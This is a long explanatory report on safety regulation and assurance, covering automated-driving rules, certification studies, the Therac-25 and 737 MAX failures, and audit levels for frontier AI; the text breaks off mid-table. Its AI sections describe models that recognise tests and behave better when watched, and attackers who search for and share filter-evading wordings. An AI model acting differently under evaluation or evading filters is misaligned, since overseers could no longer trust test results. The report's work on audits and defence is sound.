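Besides the security problem, self-driving cars pose a harder one, because they can cause a crash without any attacker or broken part. Governments have drafted two sets of rules with nearly the same technical content. One is a UN Regulation for countries with type approval, including EU members and Japan. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to put into national law. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that only the UN Regulation is binding on countries that apply it.

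The two texts differ in legal status. WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, voted on both in June 2026. It established the template on 24 June with twelve votes in favour and three abstentions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The binding regulation, provisionally numbered 185, has no legal force yet. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the treaty's members six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one fifth of them do. It can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected this to happen in about a month, which is sooner than the treaty allows. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from CLEPA, the European association of car suppliers, gave a more accurate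 forecast of late 2026 or early 2027.

The rules combine four kinds of evidence. Suppose a company wants approval for a self-driving taxi that operates in one city, by day, at up to 50 km/h. One hazard is a child running out from behind a parked van.

The company needs a safety management system that makes somebody responsible for finding such hazards and acting on them, from the first design until the taxis leave service. Auditors inspect that system. The company must also write a **safety case**, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the taxi poses no unreasonable risk. The company might argue that the taxi can cope with hidden pedestrians because it slows down beside parked vans, and cite tests of how far away it can detect a child.

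Those tests take place in simulations, on a track and on public roads. Simulation lets the company try thousands of combinations of speed, distance and weather, but the results mean little if the simulated brakes work better than the real ones. Companies must therefore show that their simulation tools are credible, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes the January draft of the template. Authorities can ask for demonstrations or more tests.

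Once the taxis are on the road, the company has to monitor them and report serious events. If they repeatedly brake late on wet leaves, it must investigate and update its list of hazards. Each vehicle also needs a data recorder, so that investigators don't have to rely on the company's account of a crash.

The weak point is the standard all this evidence has to meet. The taxi must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver, but the rules do not specify that driver's reaction time or crash rate. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

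The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported the template but objected to this benchmark because nobody can currently measure it. It also argued that rules about a company's processes set no minimum level of performance, and that outside review of those processes still depends on the reviewer's judgement. Carmakers have an interest in avoiding audits, and the alliance also opposed the draft's firm rule against causing collisions. But its point about processes is right, because two companies could follow the same procedure and produce taxis that differ greatly in safety.

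A more precise rule is possible for some situations. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, covers what happens when a slower car cuts in front. If the other car has been visible for long enough, the system must avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > speed difference ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

The first part is the warning time that a car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs to match the other car's speed without hitting it, and the 0.35 seconds allow for a delay. If the automated car is travelling 12 metres per second faster, it must avoid the crash whenever it has more than 1.35 seconds of warning, which an assessor can test. Writing such a formula for every event on a city street would be a much larger task, and a company might then design its taxis to pass the formulas and neglect everything else.

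Draft guidance to the new rules does not presume that one way of applying the human benchmark is better than another, but manufacturers should explain how they apply it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The European Commission has tested measures that could give early warning of danger. In US data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, GlobalAutoRegs reports. This measure could help an authority notice that a fleet is becoming less safe, but it does not determine how safe the fleet must be.

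In September 2026 the UK listed requirements in the draft regulation that have no matching assessment, and assessments that have no matching requirement. If a carmaker broke a requirement that has no assessment, the approval procedure might not reveal it. Japan has asked for work on cars that use a single AI model for the whole driving task, because investigators may struggle to find out why such a model caused a crash.

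The Netherlands has proposed an AI management system for carmakers, based partly on ISO/IEC 42001. The proposal would regulate AI through a company's processes, and it lists as one advantage that carmakers would not need product-specific AI tests or new approvals when a model changes. This would save carmakers a good deal of work, but the approval authority would no longer assess the part of the car where a small update could change how it drives, and would have to rely on the carmaker's own tests.

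The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is already binding law in the EU. It combines performance requirements, tests, an audit of the safety management system and reporting. It originally limited approvals to small numbers of vehicles. In 2026 the EU lifted that limit for cars that park themselves, but added technical requirements because many more of them could be on the road.

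In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no authority approves a model before sale. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked for comments on the template in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), but the US vote in favour does not oblige it to adopt the text. If NHTSA adopted the safety case requirement without the power to approve or refuse vehicles, a company with a weak safety case could still put its taxis on the road, and the regulator could intervene only afterwards.

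### What each approach depends on

| Rules | Who decides what is safe enough | What acts on the machine | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.36 | The operator proposes limits and the NRC approves them | Automatic reactor shutdown | The NRC, before operation and before a restart |
| Positive train control | Congress chose four events to prevent | Automatic brakes | The Federal Railroad Administration, through certification |
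| UN Regulation 155 | The carmaker assesses the risks and an authority judges the result | Security measures in the car | The approval authority |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The Act sets general properties and standards can add detail | Security functions and updates | An outside assessor for some products, authorities after sale for the rest |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | The manufacturer makes its case and an authority judges it | The driving system, including its ability to stop safely | The approval authority |

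The nuclear approach needed a measurable limit. Engineers know that too much pressure can break the vessel, they can measure pressure continuously, and they can calculate how early the control rods must fall. The IEC 61508 integrity levels add a target for how often a protection system may fail, but that target is useful only once somebody has decided when the system must act.

The railway rule relied on a mechanism that was already known to work. US regulators had ordered dozens of railways to install an early form of automatic train control in 1922, so by 2008 it was well established that equipment could stop a train at a red signal. Congress could name the events to prevent and leave engineers to build a system that worked across the country, which still took twelve years and billions of dollars. A law requiring a mechanism that nobody knew how to build would have been even less likely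 to meet its deadline.

No single limit or mechanism can protect a vehicle from every attack, so Regulation 155 depends on an authority that can refuse approval, as does the draft regulation on automated driving. This approach can cover hazards the drafters did not foresee, but it is much harder for officials to apply. An NRC inspector can compare a pressure setting with the number in the licence, whereas an official who reads a safety case for a driverless taxi has to understand the argument, notice what the company left out and be willing to keep the taxi off the road.

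## Whether certification and audits show that safeguards work

Regulators can block an unsafe AI system only after finding out that it is unsafe. Most regulators, customers and insurers can't inspect safeguards themselves, so they rely on certificates or auditors' reports. These help only if the organisation follows its documented procedures and those procedures prevent harm.

### Decoupling and the audit of paperwork

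Since at least the 1950s, sociologists have found that organisations often depart from their formal rules in practice. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why so many organisations have policies and departments that bear little relation to their daily work. They argued that organisations adopt such structures not only to coordinate work, which was the usual explanation, but also because the public, the law and the professions expect them. A company with a safety department looks responsible and is harder to accuse of negligence, whether or not the department prevents any accidents.

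The expected structure often suits the work badly, and a company that strictly checked its practice against its policies would mostly record its failures. It can avoid this by decoupling the two, keeping the formal policy while letting staff work in whatever way seems practical. Managers then inspect less and choose goals that are easy to meet. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals treat patients and try to ignore information on cure rates. Accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often go along with this by accepting credentials at face value.

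This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Meyer and Rowan thought that committed staff often kept things running in ways the rules did not allow for. For example, a company's buyers might never fill in the approval form in its purchasing policy but always phone the manager before a large order. An auditor who read the form would learn nothing about the phone calls, and an AI agent that replaced the buyers would not make them.

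Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, described a second kind of decoupling, a gap between means and ends, in which an organisation follows its policy but the policy does not achieve its purpose. They argued that this gap had become more common than the one between policy and practice as outsiders demanded more accountability. If the developer that promised to filter out requests for help with biological weapons switched the filter off, its practice would no longer match its policy. If the filter checked every message but missed most requests in Korean, practice would match policy, but people could still get help by asking in Korean. An auditor who compared the policy with the filter's logs would catch only the first problem.

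Monitoring can make this second gap worse. Bromley and Powell argued that when nobody can tell whether a practice works, organisations that try to monitor it develop complicated internal structures, reform themselves constantly and often divert resources from their main goals.

Power (1999) argued in *The Audit Society* that as demand for audits grew, auditors increasingly examined an organisation's control systems instead of its work, and organisations changed what they did to make it easier to audit. An auditor of the ranking tool could confirm from signed minutes that the company held a bias review every quarter, but never find out whether the rankings had changed. The engineers who wrote those minutes would also have had less time to fix the model.

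These theories explain how a certificate could become an empty formality but not how often it does. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power returned to the criticism that he tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means studying cases where the effect has already appeared. He had already argued in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019) that auditing does not inherently undermine an organisation's purpose and may even serve it. Finding out whether it undermines or serves that purpose requires data on outcomes.

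### Injuries and pollution at certified sites

The best data come from older management-system standards for workplace safety and the environment. Like ISO/IEC 42001, they require policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits, and leave most decisions about safeguards to the company.

OHSAS 18001, the main workplace safety standard of this kind until ISO 45001 replaced it, set no maximum injury rate. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. To separate this selection effect from the effect of certification, the researchers matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had seemed about equally likely to seek a certificate,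 then compared how injuries changed in each group. If injuries fell from ten a year to seven at a certified factory and from ten to nine at its match, the estimated effect of certification would be two fewer injuries a year.

Researchers estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases leading to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%. BSI, which sells such certificates, called the research conclusive proof of the standard's benefits and said the research covered roughly 300 certified workplaces.

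A larger Danish study, by contrast, found little sign that certification reduced accidents. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 matched uncertified ones between 2010 and 2018. The risk of a severe accident at the certified workplaces was already 14% lower two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after. The study also found no reduction in reportable accidents overall.

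Both results could be right. A company preparing for its first audit may repair its machine guards months before it is certified, so the improvement would appear in the pre-certification figures. Dyreborg and colleagues could not tell whether this had happened or whether safer workplaces had been more eager to get certified. The injury data also differ. US employers report their own figures to the government survey, so a change in how carefully they record minor injuries could look like a change in safety.

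Matching cannot completely remove the selection effect, because researchers can match workplaces only on recorded characteristics. Suppose a new factory manager who cares about safety applies for certification and also replaces the most dangerous machines. Injuries will fall after certification, but replacing the machines would have reduced them anyway.

This uncertainty matters less to a buyer than to a lawmaker. In both studies, certified workplaces were safer on average, so a buyer choosing between two suppliers learns something from the certificate. A law making certification compulsory would also apply to companies that had never wanted it, and studies of voluntary certification can't show how those companies would behave.

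The evidence on ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, is also mixed. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined more than 3,000 US facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after adjusting for past emissions and violations. A companion study, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Regulation* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), measured how long each of 3,709 facilities was in breach of clean air rules in 2000 and 2001. The roughly 4% that had joined ISO 14001 spent about 1.8 fewer months in breach over those 24 months, a difference of 7.7 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about a week to nearly three and a half months.

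In this study, by contrast, facilities with middling compliance records were the most likely to join, while those that always or never complied with the law were the least likely. To adjust for this, Potoski and Prakash assumed that a facility's earlier emissions affected its later compliance only by changing how likely it was to join. That assumption is debatable, since a plant with high emissions may also have more equipment that could put it in violation, but the result held when they dropped it.

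Companies may also concentrate on the harm that outsiders notice. Potoski and Prakash tested this in *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data from 1991 to 2005. Across 138 countries, a 1% rise in ISO 14001 adoption was associated with a 0.064% fall in emissions of sulphur dioxide, an air pollutant. In the 72 countries with data on water pollution, which they considered less visible, they found no significant link. National figures cannot show what any one company did, but this pattern would be expected if companies used the standard mainly to improve how they look to outsiders.

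The effect also varies by site. In *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu studied US makers of transport equipment. Certification reduced on-site releases of toxic chemicals only at the 10% of sites that released the most.

Studying legal requirements instead of voluntary programmes avoids part of the selection problem. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared about 31,000 plants inside and outside 14 US states that had required plants handling toxic chemicals to review their production and plan how to reduce risk. The laws did not prescribe a technique or a result, but plants under them cut their toxic releases more than the others did. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also found strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution. Some doubt remains, because states that passed these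 laws may have differed in other ways, and the plants reported their own releases. Still, the findings favour process rules. A plant that has to list its toxic chemicals may find that it could easily use less of some of them.

An average for certified sites hides differences between them. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, studied how thoroughly US facilities with ISO 14001 certificates implemented the standard. Those that implemented it well had better environmental results than those that implemented it poorly. Both groups held the same certificate, so a customer could not have used it to tell them apart.

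Audits may be less reliable partly because of who pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which randomly selected factories were assigned auditors instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit on particles in their smoke, when 59% actually did. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

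This experiment is stronger evidence than the certification studies because random assignment rules out selection effects. The auditors measured chimney emissions, so their success is better evidence for audits that test results than for audits that check whether a company has a procedure.

### The Therac-25 and the Boeing 737 MAX

An honest audit can still miss a danger if the company's safety analysis is wrong. The Therac-25, a radiation machine built by the Canadian company AECL, treated cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, and this beam was about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. If the strong beam fired without the target in place, the patient received a massive overdose.

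The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by AECL. Earlier models had hardware interlocks, separate circuits that stopped the beam if parts were in the wrong position, but AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and several died. Leveson and Turner traced the causes in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). At a clinic in Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds. The software was still adjusting the machine's magnets and did not register the correction. The older Therac-20 had the same software fault, but its interlocks shut the machine off, so the fault only blew fuses.

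AECL's safety analysis covered failures of the computer's hardware but left out software errors. It gave a probability of four in a billion that the computer would select the wrong mode, without justifying the number. After an overdose in Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty switch, changed the design and calculated that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. The overdoses continued, and a repair programme added independent hardware protection only in 1987.

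An auditor who asked for a hazard analysis of the Therac-25 would have received one full of precise figures. Comparing the machine with the Therac-20 would have been more useful, because it would have shown that AECL had replaced a safeguard with software that nobody had analysed for safety.

Boeing's process was much more elaborate. MCAS, the software that pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX, went through a formal hazard assessment. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic" on the severity scale that also sets software levels under DO-178C. A major failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a catastrophic one may occur only once in a billion and must never result from a single fault. The lower rating therefore allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor at a time.

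The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption did not reproduce a faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not face the confusing alarms that a real fault would cause. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but kept the rating. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the review to Boeing employees.

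Each step followed from the one before, as functional safety standards intend, but the first step, an assumption about pilots, was wrong. An auditor who checked only whether the design matched the hazard rating would have approved it. Finding the mistake required questioning that assumption, for example by putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator with every alarm sounding. Boeing's later redesign makes MCAS compare two sensors and stay off if they disagree, a simple form of technical enforcement that a higher hazard rating would probably have required from the start.

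### Assurance levels for frontier AI

No study comparable to the studies of injuries and pollution shows whether audited AI developers cause less harm. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models and found that most of the mechanisms had been argued for rather than measured.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit of a leading AI developer deserves. Audits at higher levels take longer, give auditors more access and rely less on the developer's word:

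| Level | Typical length | What auditors can see and do | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Query several versions of a model, switch safety classifiers on and off, read selected documents, interview key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Remove and examine every safeguard, see some of the model's internal workings, check logs and decision records, interview staff across departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
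| AAL-3, high | Several years | Inspect all models fully, monitor them continuously, examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Use tamper-evident logs, check the computing hardware, make unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

At AAL-1, auditors can test the biological weapons filter directly by sending the model the same dangerous requests with the filter on and off and counting how many get through. But they largely have to trust the developer that customers get the same model and filter, and that staff follow the written procedures.

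At AAL-2, auditors can check both. They compare the model they tested with the one in use, repeat a sample of the developer's own tests, and read the records of release decisions. They also ask staff in different departments how those decisions are made. An auditor might discover that managers had switched the filter off for a large customer. This is the first level at which an audit can detect a gap between policy and practice, though it can do so only in the areas the auditors examine.

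The two highest levels address deception by developers. At AAL-3, auditors could see the developer's use of computing power, which would make it hard to hide a major training run. At AAL-4, auditors assume that a well-funded developer is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It gives rough cost estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. In January 2026 it predicted that AAL-2 audits would become practical by the middle of the year, but described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as not yet feasible. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that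 evaluate, audit or insure AI, so they may benefit if audits become common. The proposal is untested at the higher levels.

Outside evaluators have often worked with less access than AAL-2 would require. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, evaluators can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words. White-box access gives them full access to the model, including the ability to retrain it, which can reveal dangerous capabilities that ordinary requests do not. Evaluators often get black-box access for days rather than weeks. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with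 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

Developers have some reason to be cautious, because an evaluator who can disable safeguards could misuse the model, and one who works for several developers could pass on secrets. Charnock and colleagues think developers can largely manage these risks, for example by letting evaluators run deeper tests through a controlled interface instead of handing over the model.

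Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or the software around it. They propose that each finding state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and lapse when any of them changes. If an update improved the model's Korean, for example, the developer might have to arrange new tests of the filter before relying on the old result.

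Another weakness is that developers pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues want to ban fees that depend on the audit's outcome, but they accept that an auditor may still go easy on a developer in the hope of future work. They call for urgent research into alternatives to direct payment. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a central fund and repeat measurements could help, though checking smoke against a legal limit is much simpler than judging a frontier model.

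Illinois is requiring audits before these questions are settled. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on disclosure and incident reports instead. The value of the Illinois audits will depend largely on how much access auditors get. An auditor who saw only documents could correctly report that a developer had followed its framework, even if the filter that framework described barely worked.

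### Safety cases

AAL-2 auditors would also read the developer's safety cases without redactions. A safety case starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The self-driving taxi needed one for approval, and a developer can write one for an AI model in the same way.

Suppose the main claim is that a chatbot gives no significant help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The developer might support it with three smaller claims: the filter blocks nearly all dangerous requests, every message passes through the filter, and staff notice users who keep trying to get around it. Test results could support the first, a diagram of the software the second, and records of suspended accounts the third. The developer would also have to state its assumptions, for example that nobody has stolen the model and run it without the filter.

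This gives an auditor more to check than a list of procedures does. If business customers can reach the model by a route that skips the filter, the second claim is false and the main claim fails, even if the test results are good. Under the proposed levels, AAL-2 auditors would verify most or all parts of the argument, and AAL-3 auditors would verify every part that matters.

A safety case can also be written without checking whether the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been in service for 30 years, and they treated their task as documenting that. The main contractor finished its work with 40%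 of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified. A developer that writes a safety case after deciding to release a model will also be tempted to assume that the model is safe. An auditor should therefore look for evidence against the safety case's main claim, including hazards that the developer never listed.

Developers often publish safety claims without the evidence behind them. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, list what a reader would need to check common claims. To check that a model refuses 94% of harmful requests, for example, a reader needs the requests, the rules for judging the answers and the exact version of the model. Developers usually withhold the requests. When they report that outside testers found the model gave no significant help with dangerous weapons, they almost never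 publish the test procedure or explain what would have counted as significant.

Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that some of this information is too dangerous to publish, and propose that reviewers at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, see it in confidence. If confidential review is impossible, the paper may still describe the result, but may not present it as evidence that a model is safe enough to release. Auditors could likewise limit each conclusion to what they were able to check.

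### Proof that a control ran and proof that it prevented harm

**Assurance evidence** consists of the records, test results and arguments showing that a control exists, ran and had its effect. Each of these needs different evidence:

| Question about the filter | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | The code and settings in the product that customers use | Whether it checks every message |
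| Did it run? | Logs that nobody can alter, covering all messages | Whether its decisions were right |
| Does it stop attacks? | Results of skilled attacks with the filter on and off | Attacks the testers did not try |
| Did it prevent harm? | A comparison with what would have happened without it | Usually a great deal |

A log of 3,000 messages blocked last month shows that the filter ran, but not that it stopped dangerous requests. All 3,000 might have come from biology students, while a dangerous request written in Korean got through. If the number fell to 1,000, it could mean that fewer people were making dangerous requests or that they had learned how to avoid the filter.

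The payment check is easier to assess. If it blocks an order for 40,000 euros, the auditor can ask the manager whether the order was genuine. If the order was fraudulent, the log is close to proof that the check prevented a loss, unless someone would have noticed the fraud before the money left.

A few years without a rare disaster are weak evidence that a safeguard works. If a type of AI catastrophe would happen once every ten years on average without any safeguard, the chance of three years passing without one would be about 74% (e^−0.3) even if the safeguard did nothing. Auditors therefore must use indirect measures, such as how often skilled attackers succeed, how long they need, and how much the model's answers would help a novice. Engineers face a similar problem with a reactor's shutdown system, but they can calculate how many accidents a given failure rate would allow, whereas nobody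 can reliably calculate the number of attacks from a jailbreak success rate.

Unlike a valve or a brake, an AI model might recognise an audit and behave better during it than afterwards. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which found that models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. AAL-2 auditors would look for this by examining the model's internal workings. A fixed control outside the model, such as the payment check, is less exposed to the problem because it applies the same rule whether or not the model has recognised a test.

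Where harm is common, companies can measure it directly. The recruitment company could introduce its lock on rejections in a random half of its customers' offices and wait six months before extending it to the rest. It could use logs to confirm that the lock ran in the first group, then compare how often applicants who had taken parental leave reached an interview in each group. This would show whether the lock made any difference, without the selection effects that complicate the studies of OHSAS 18001. If the two rates were the same, the recruiters were probably confirming the tool's rejections without reading them.

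## What stands in the way of technical standards for AI

The recruitment company's trial of its lock would take six months, and its engineers might replace the ranking model twice in that time. The trial would then produce good evidence about a version of the tool that the company had stopped selling. Model changes are one of several obstacles to technical standards for AI, and some of the others are harder to remove.

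### Varying outputs and changing models

A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so a tester who sends the same dangerous request twice may get a refusal and then an answer. Engineers can remove much of this variation by fixing the hardware, the software versions and the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random choices). Bisconti and Galisai point out that these conditions often differ from real use, where a service runs on many machines under a changing load. A standard that required identical answers would therefore test a setup that few customers have.

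Under this proposal, laboratories would compare measured properties instead of individual answers. A laboratory would first test the biological weapons filter with fixed seeds and versions. It would then change the conditions in controlled ways, for example by rewording the requests or switching hardware, and report how much the result changed. If the filter blocked 97% of dangerous requests in the first test and between 96% and 98% in ten varied ones, a second laboratory that measured 91% would know to look for a difference in the model or the requests. The provider would supply the test environment and declare which parts of the system behave randomly.

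This would let two laboratories agree on a figure of 97%, but somebody still has to decide whether 97% is enough. A stable average can also hide a rare but serious failure.

Few providers can afford to repeat every test after every update. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to specify what a provider monitors continuously, what it tests periodically and which changes call for a formal reassessment. Each day, the recruitment company might track rejections of applicants who had taken parental leave, and each quarter it might compare paired applications. It would reassess the whole tool if it retrained the model or began selling to a new industry. It would have to write this rule down in advance so that it couldn't later dismiss an inconvenient update as minor.

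It is hard to write a rule for when a change to an AI system should require a full reassessment. If every update required one, companies might put off security repairs. If only a new model did, engineers could change a system's behaviour considerably by rewriting its instructions, without triggering a reassessment. A standard could instead require a short set of tests after each change, and a full reassessment if any result moved by more than a stated amount. The tests would still miss changes in behaviour that they did not cover.

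### General standards and sector profiles

The right pass mark for a test depends on what the system does and how people respond to it. A miss rate that people accept in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that helps diagnose patients. In one of Bisconti and Galisai's examples, a model predicts when equipment will fail, and the risk depends on how operators read its estimates and how false alarms affect their trust. A general standard can require a test for all these systems, but it cannot sensibly set one pass mark for them.

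Bisconti and Galisai therefore propose two layers. The general standard defines families of tests, and a **sector profile**, a standard for one kind of use, sets the limits for those tests. For a tool that sorts emergency patients, the profile could specify the share of seriously ill patients it must flag (sensitivity) and the share of the others it must leave unflagged (specificity). It would also state how common serious illness is among the patients, which makes a large difference.

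If a tool with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity is used on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are seriously ill, it flags 95 patients correctly and 45 wrongly, so about two thirds of its alerts are right. If only 10 are seriously ill, it flags 9 or 10 correctly and about 50 wrongly, and nurses who find that five in six alerts are false may start to ignore them. A profile for railways could use the same tests with different limits, so laboratories could reuse their equipment and skills.

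Someone has to write these profiles, and none of the main European drafts is specific to recruitment. Those writing profiles for medical devices and railways can build on established safety authorities and test methods. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, explain that national authorities for products already under EU safety law coordinate through a group for each sector. They found it unclear whether areas newly covered by the AI Act, such as recruitment, would get anything similar.

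With two layers, each authority may also assume that another has checked a safeguard. In Ireland, Lewis and colleagues counted ten agencies and departments supervising products under existing EU laws, plus nine bodies that protect fundamental rights. Bisconti and Galisai recommend cross-training and cooperation between sector and digital authorities. This would help, but it would not settle which authority is responsible for a particular control. A profile could settle that by naming the authority beside each requirement.

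### How many tests a low failure rate needs

A profile with clear limits is useful only if somebody can test them. OECD economist Luis Aranda said at a 2026 summit that standards describe what good looks like but "don't tell you how to measure good", according to White's *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*.

For rare failures, the arithmetic is simple but demanding. Let *p* be the share of trials on which a system fails. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

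(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%. To support a rate of 0.0005, the limit for the reactor's shutdown, the tester needs about 6,000 trials. Each failure along the way raises the number:

| Failures seen | Trials needed to support a rate of 0.0005 |
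|---|---|
| 0 | About 6,000 |
| 1 | About 9,500 |
| 2 | About 12,600 |
| 3 | About 15,500 |

A system that only just meets the limit will usually fail such a test. A system with a true failure rate of 0.0004 has a 9% chance of completing 6,000 trials without a failure, and even one with a rate of 0.0001 has only a 55% chance. Providers will therefore be tempted to repeat the test. A system exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time, so a provider that ran the test 14 times and reported only the best result would have about an even chance of passing. A standard has to fix the number of trials in advance and require providers to report every attempt.

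The cost of an assessment depends on who judges the results. Software can check 6,000 payments in minutes, but if a biologist needs five minutes to judge whether each of a chatbot's answers is dangerous, 6,000 answers take 500 hours. The provider has to pay for that work again after any update that triggers a full reassessment.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and representative. Suppose a tester writes 60 dangerous requests and rewords each one 100 times. If the filter treats all the versions of a request alike, the tester has effectively run 60 trials, not 6,000, and a clean result shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 5%. The same applies to any small group within the tests. If 60 of 6,000 independent requests are in Korean and the filter blocks them all, the tester knows only that the filter probably misses fewer than 5% of Korean requests.

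An attacker breaks the assumption that trials are representative. Nothing steers a reactor towards the one combination of sensor readings that its program mishandles, but an attacker searches for such inputs. If a filter misses one dangerous request in 2,000, an attacker who tries 6,000 different random ones has a 95% chance of at least one success. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer. Once a wording works reliably, the attacker can reuse and share it, and the filter's failure rate against that wording is close to 100%. The rate of one in 2,000, measured on the tester's mix of requests, therefore predicts little about how often the filter will fail against an attacker.

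A model that behaves better when it recognises a test breaks the same assumption.

Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards should require regularly expanded libraries of simulated attacks, as well as attack testing by teams independent of the developers. This would catch known weaknesses and make results easier to compare. A standard could also specify the attackers' skill, time and access. A test might then show that five experts failed to defeat a filter in 200 hours. That result would be useful, but it would not give a failure rate for next year's attacks.

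The provider can also make searching harder by suspending accounts, for example after 20 blocked requests. An attacker guessing at random would then have about a 1% chance of success per account and would need about 300 accounts to make 6,000 attempts. A tester can verify this limit exactly because it is a fixed check that counts refusals, but the attacker might still find a way to open 300 accounts.

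### Bringing AI into functional safety

Engineers who want to use AI in chemical plants and cars face the measurement problem directly. In 2024 ISO and IEC published guidance for them, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It rates an AI component first by its connection to a safety function. For the reactor with the automatic shutdown, the levels could look like this:

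| Usage level | Role of the AI component | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make automatic decisions in the safety system | It decides when to shut the reactor down |
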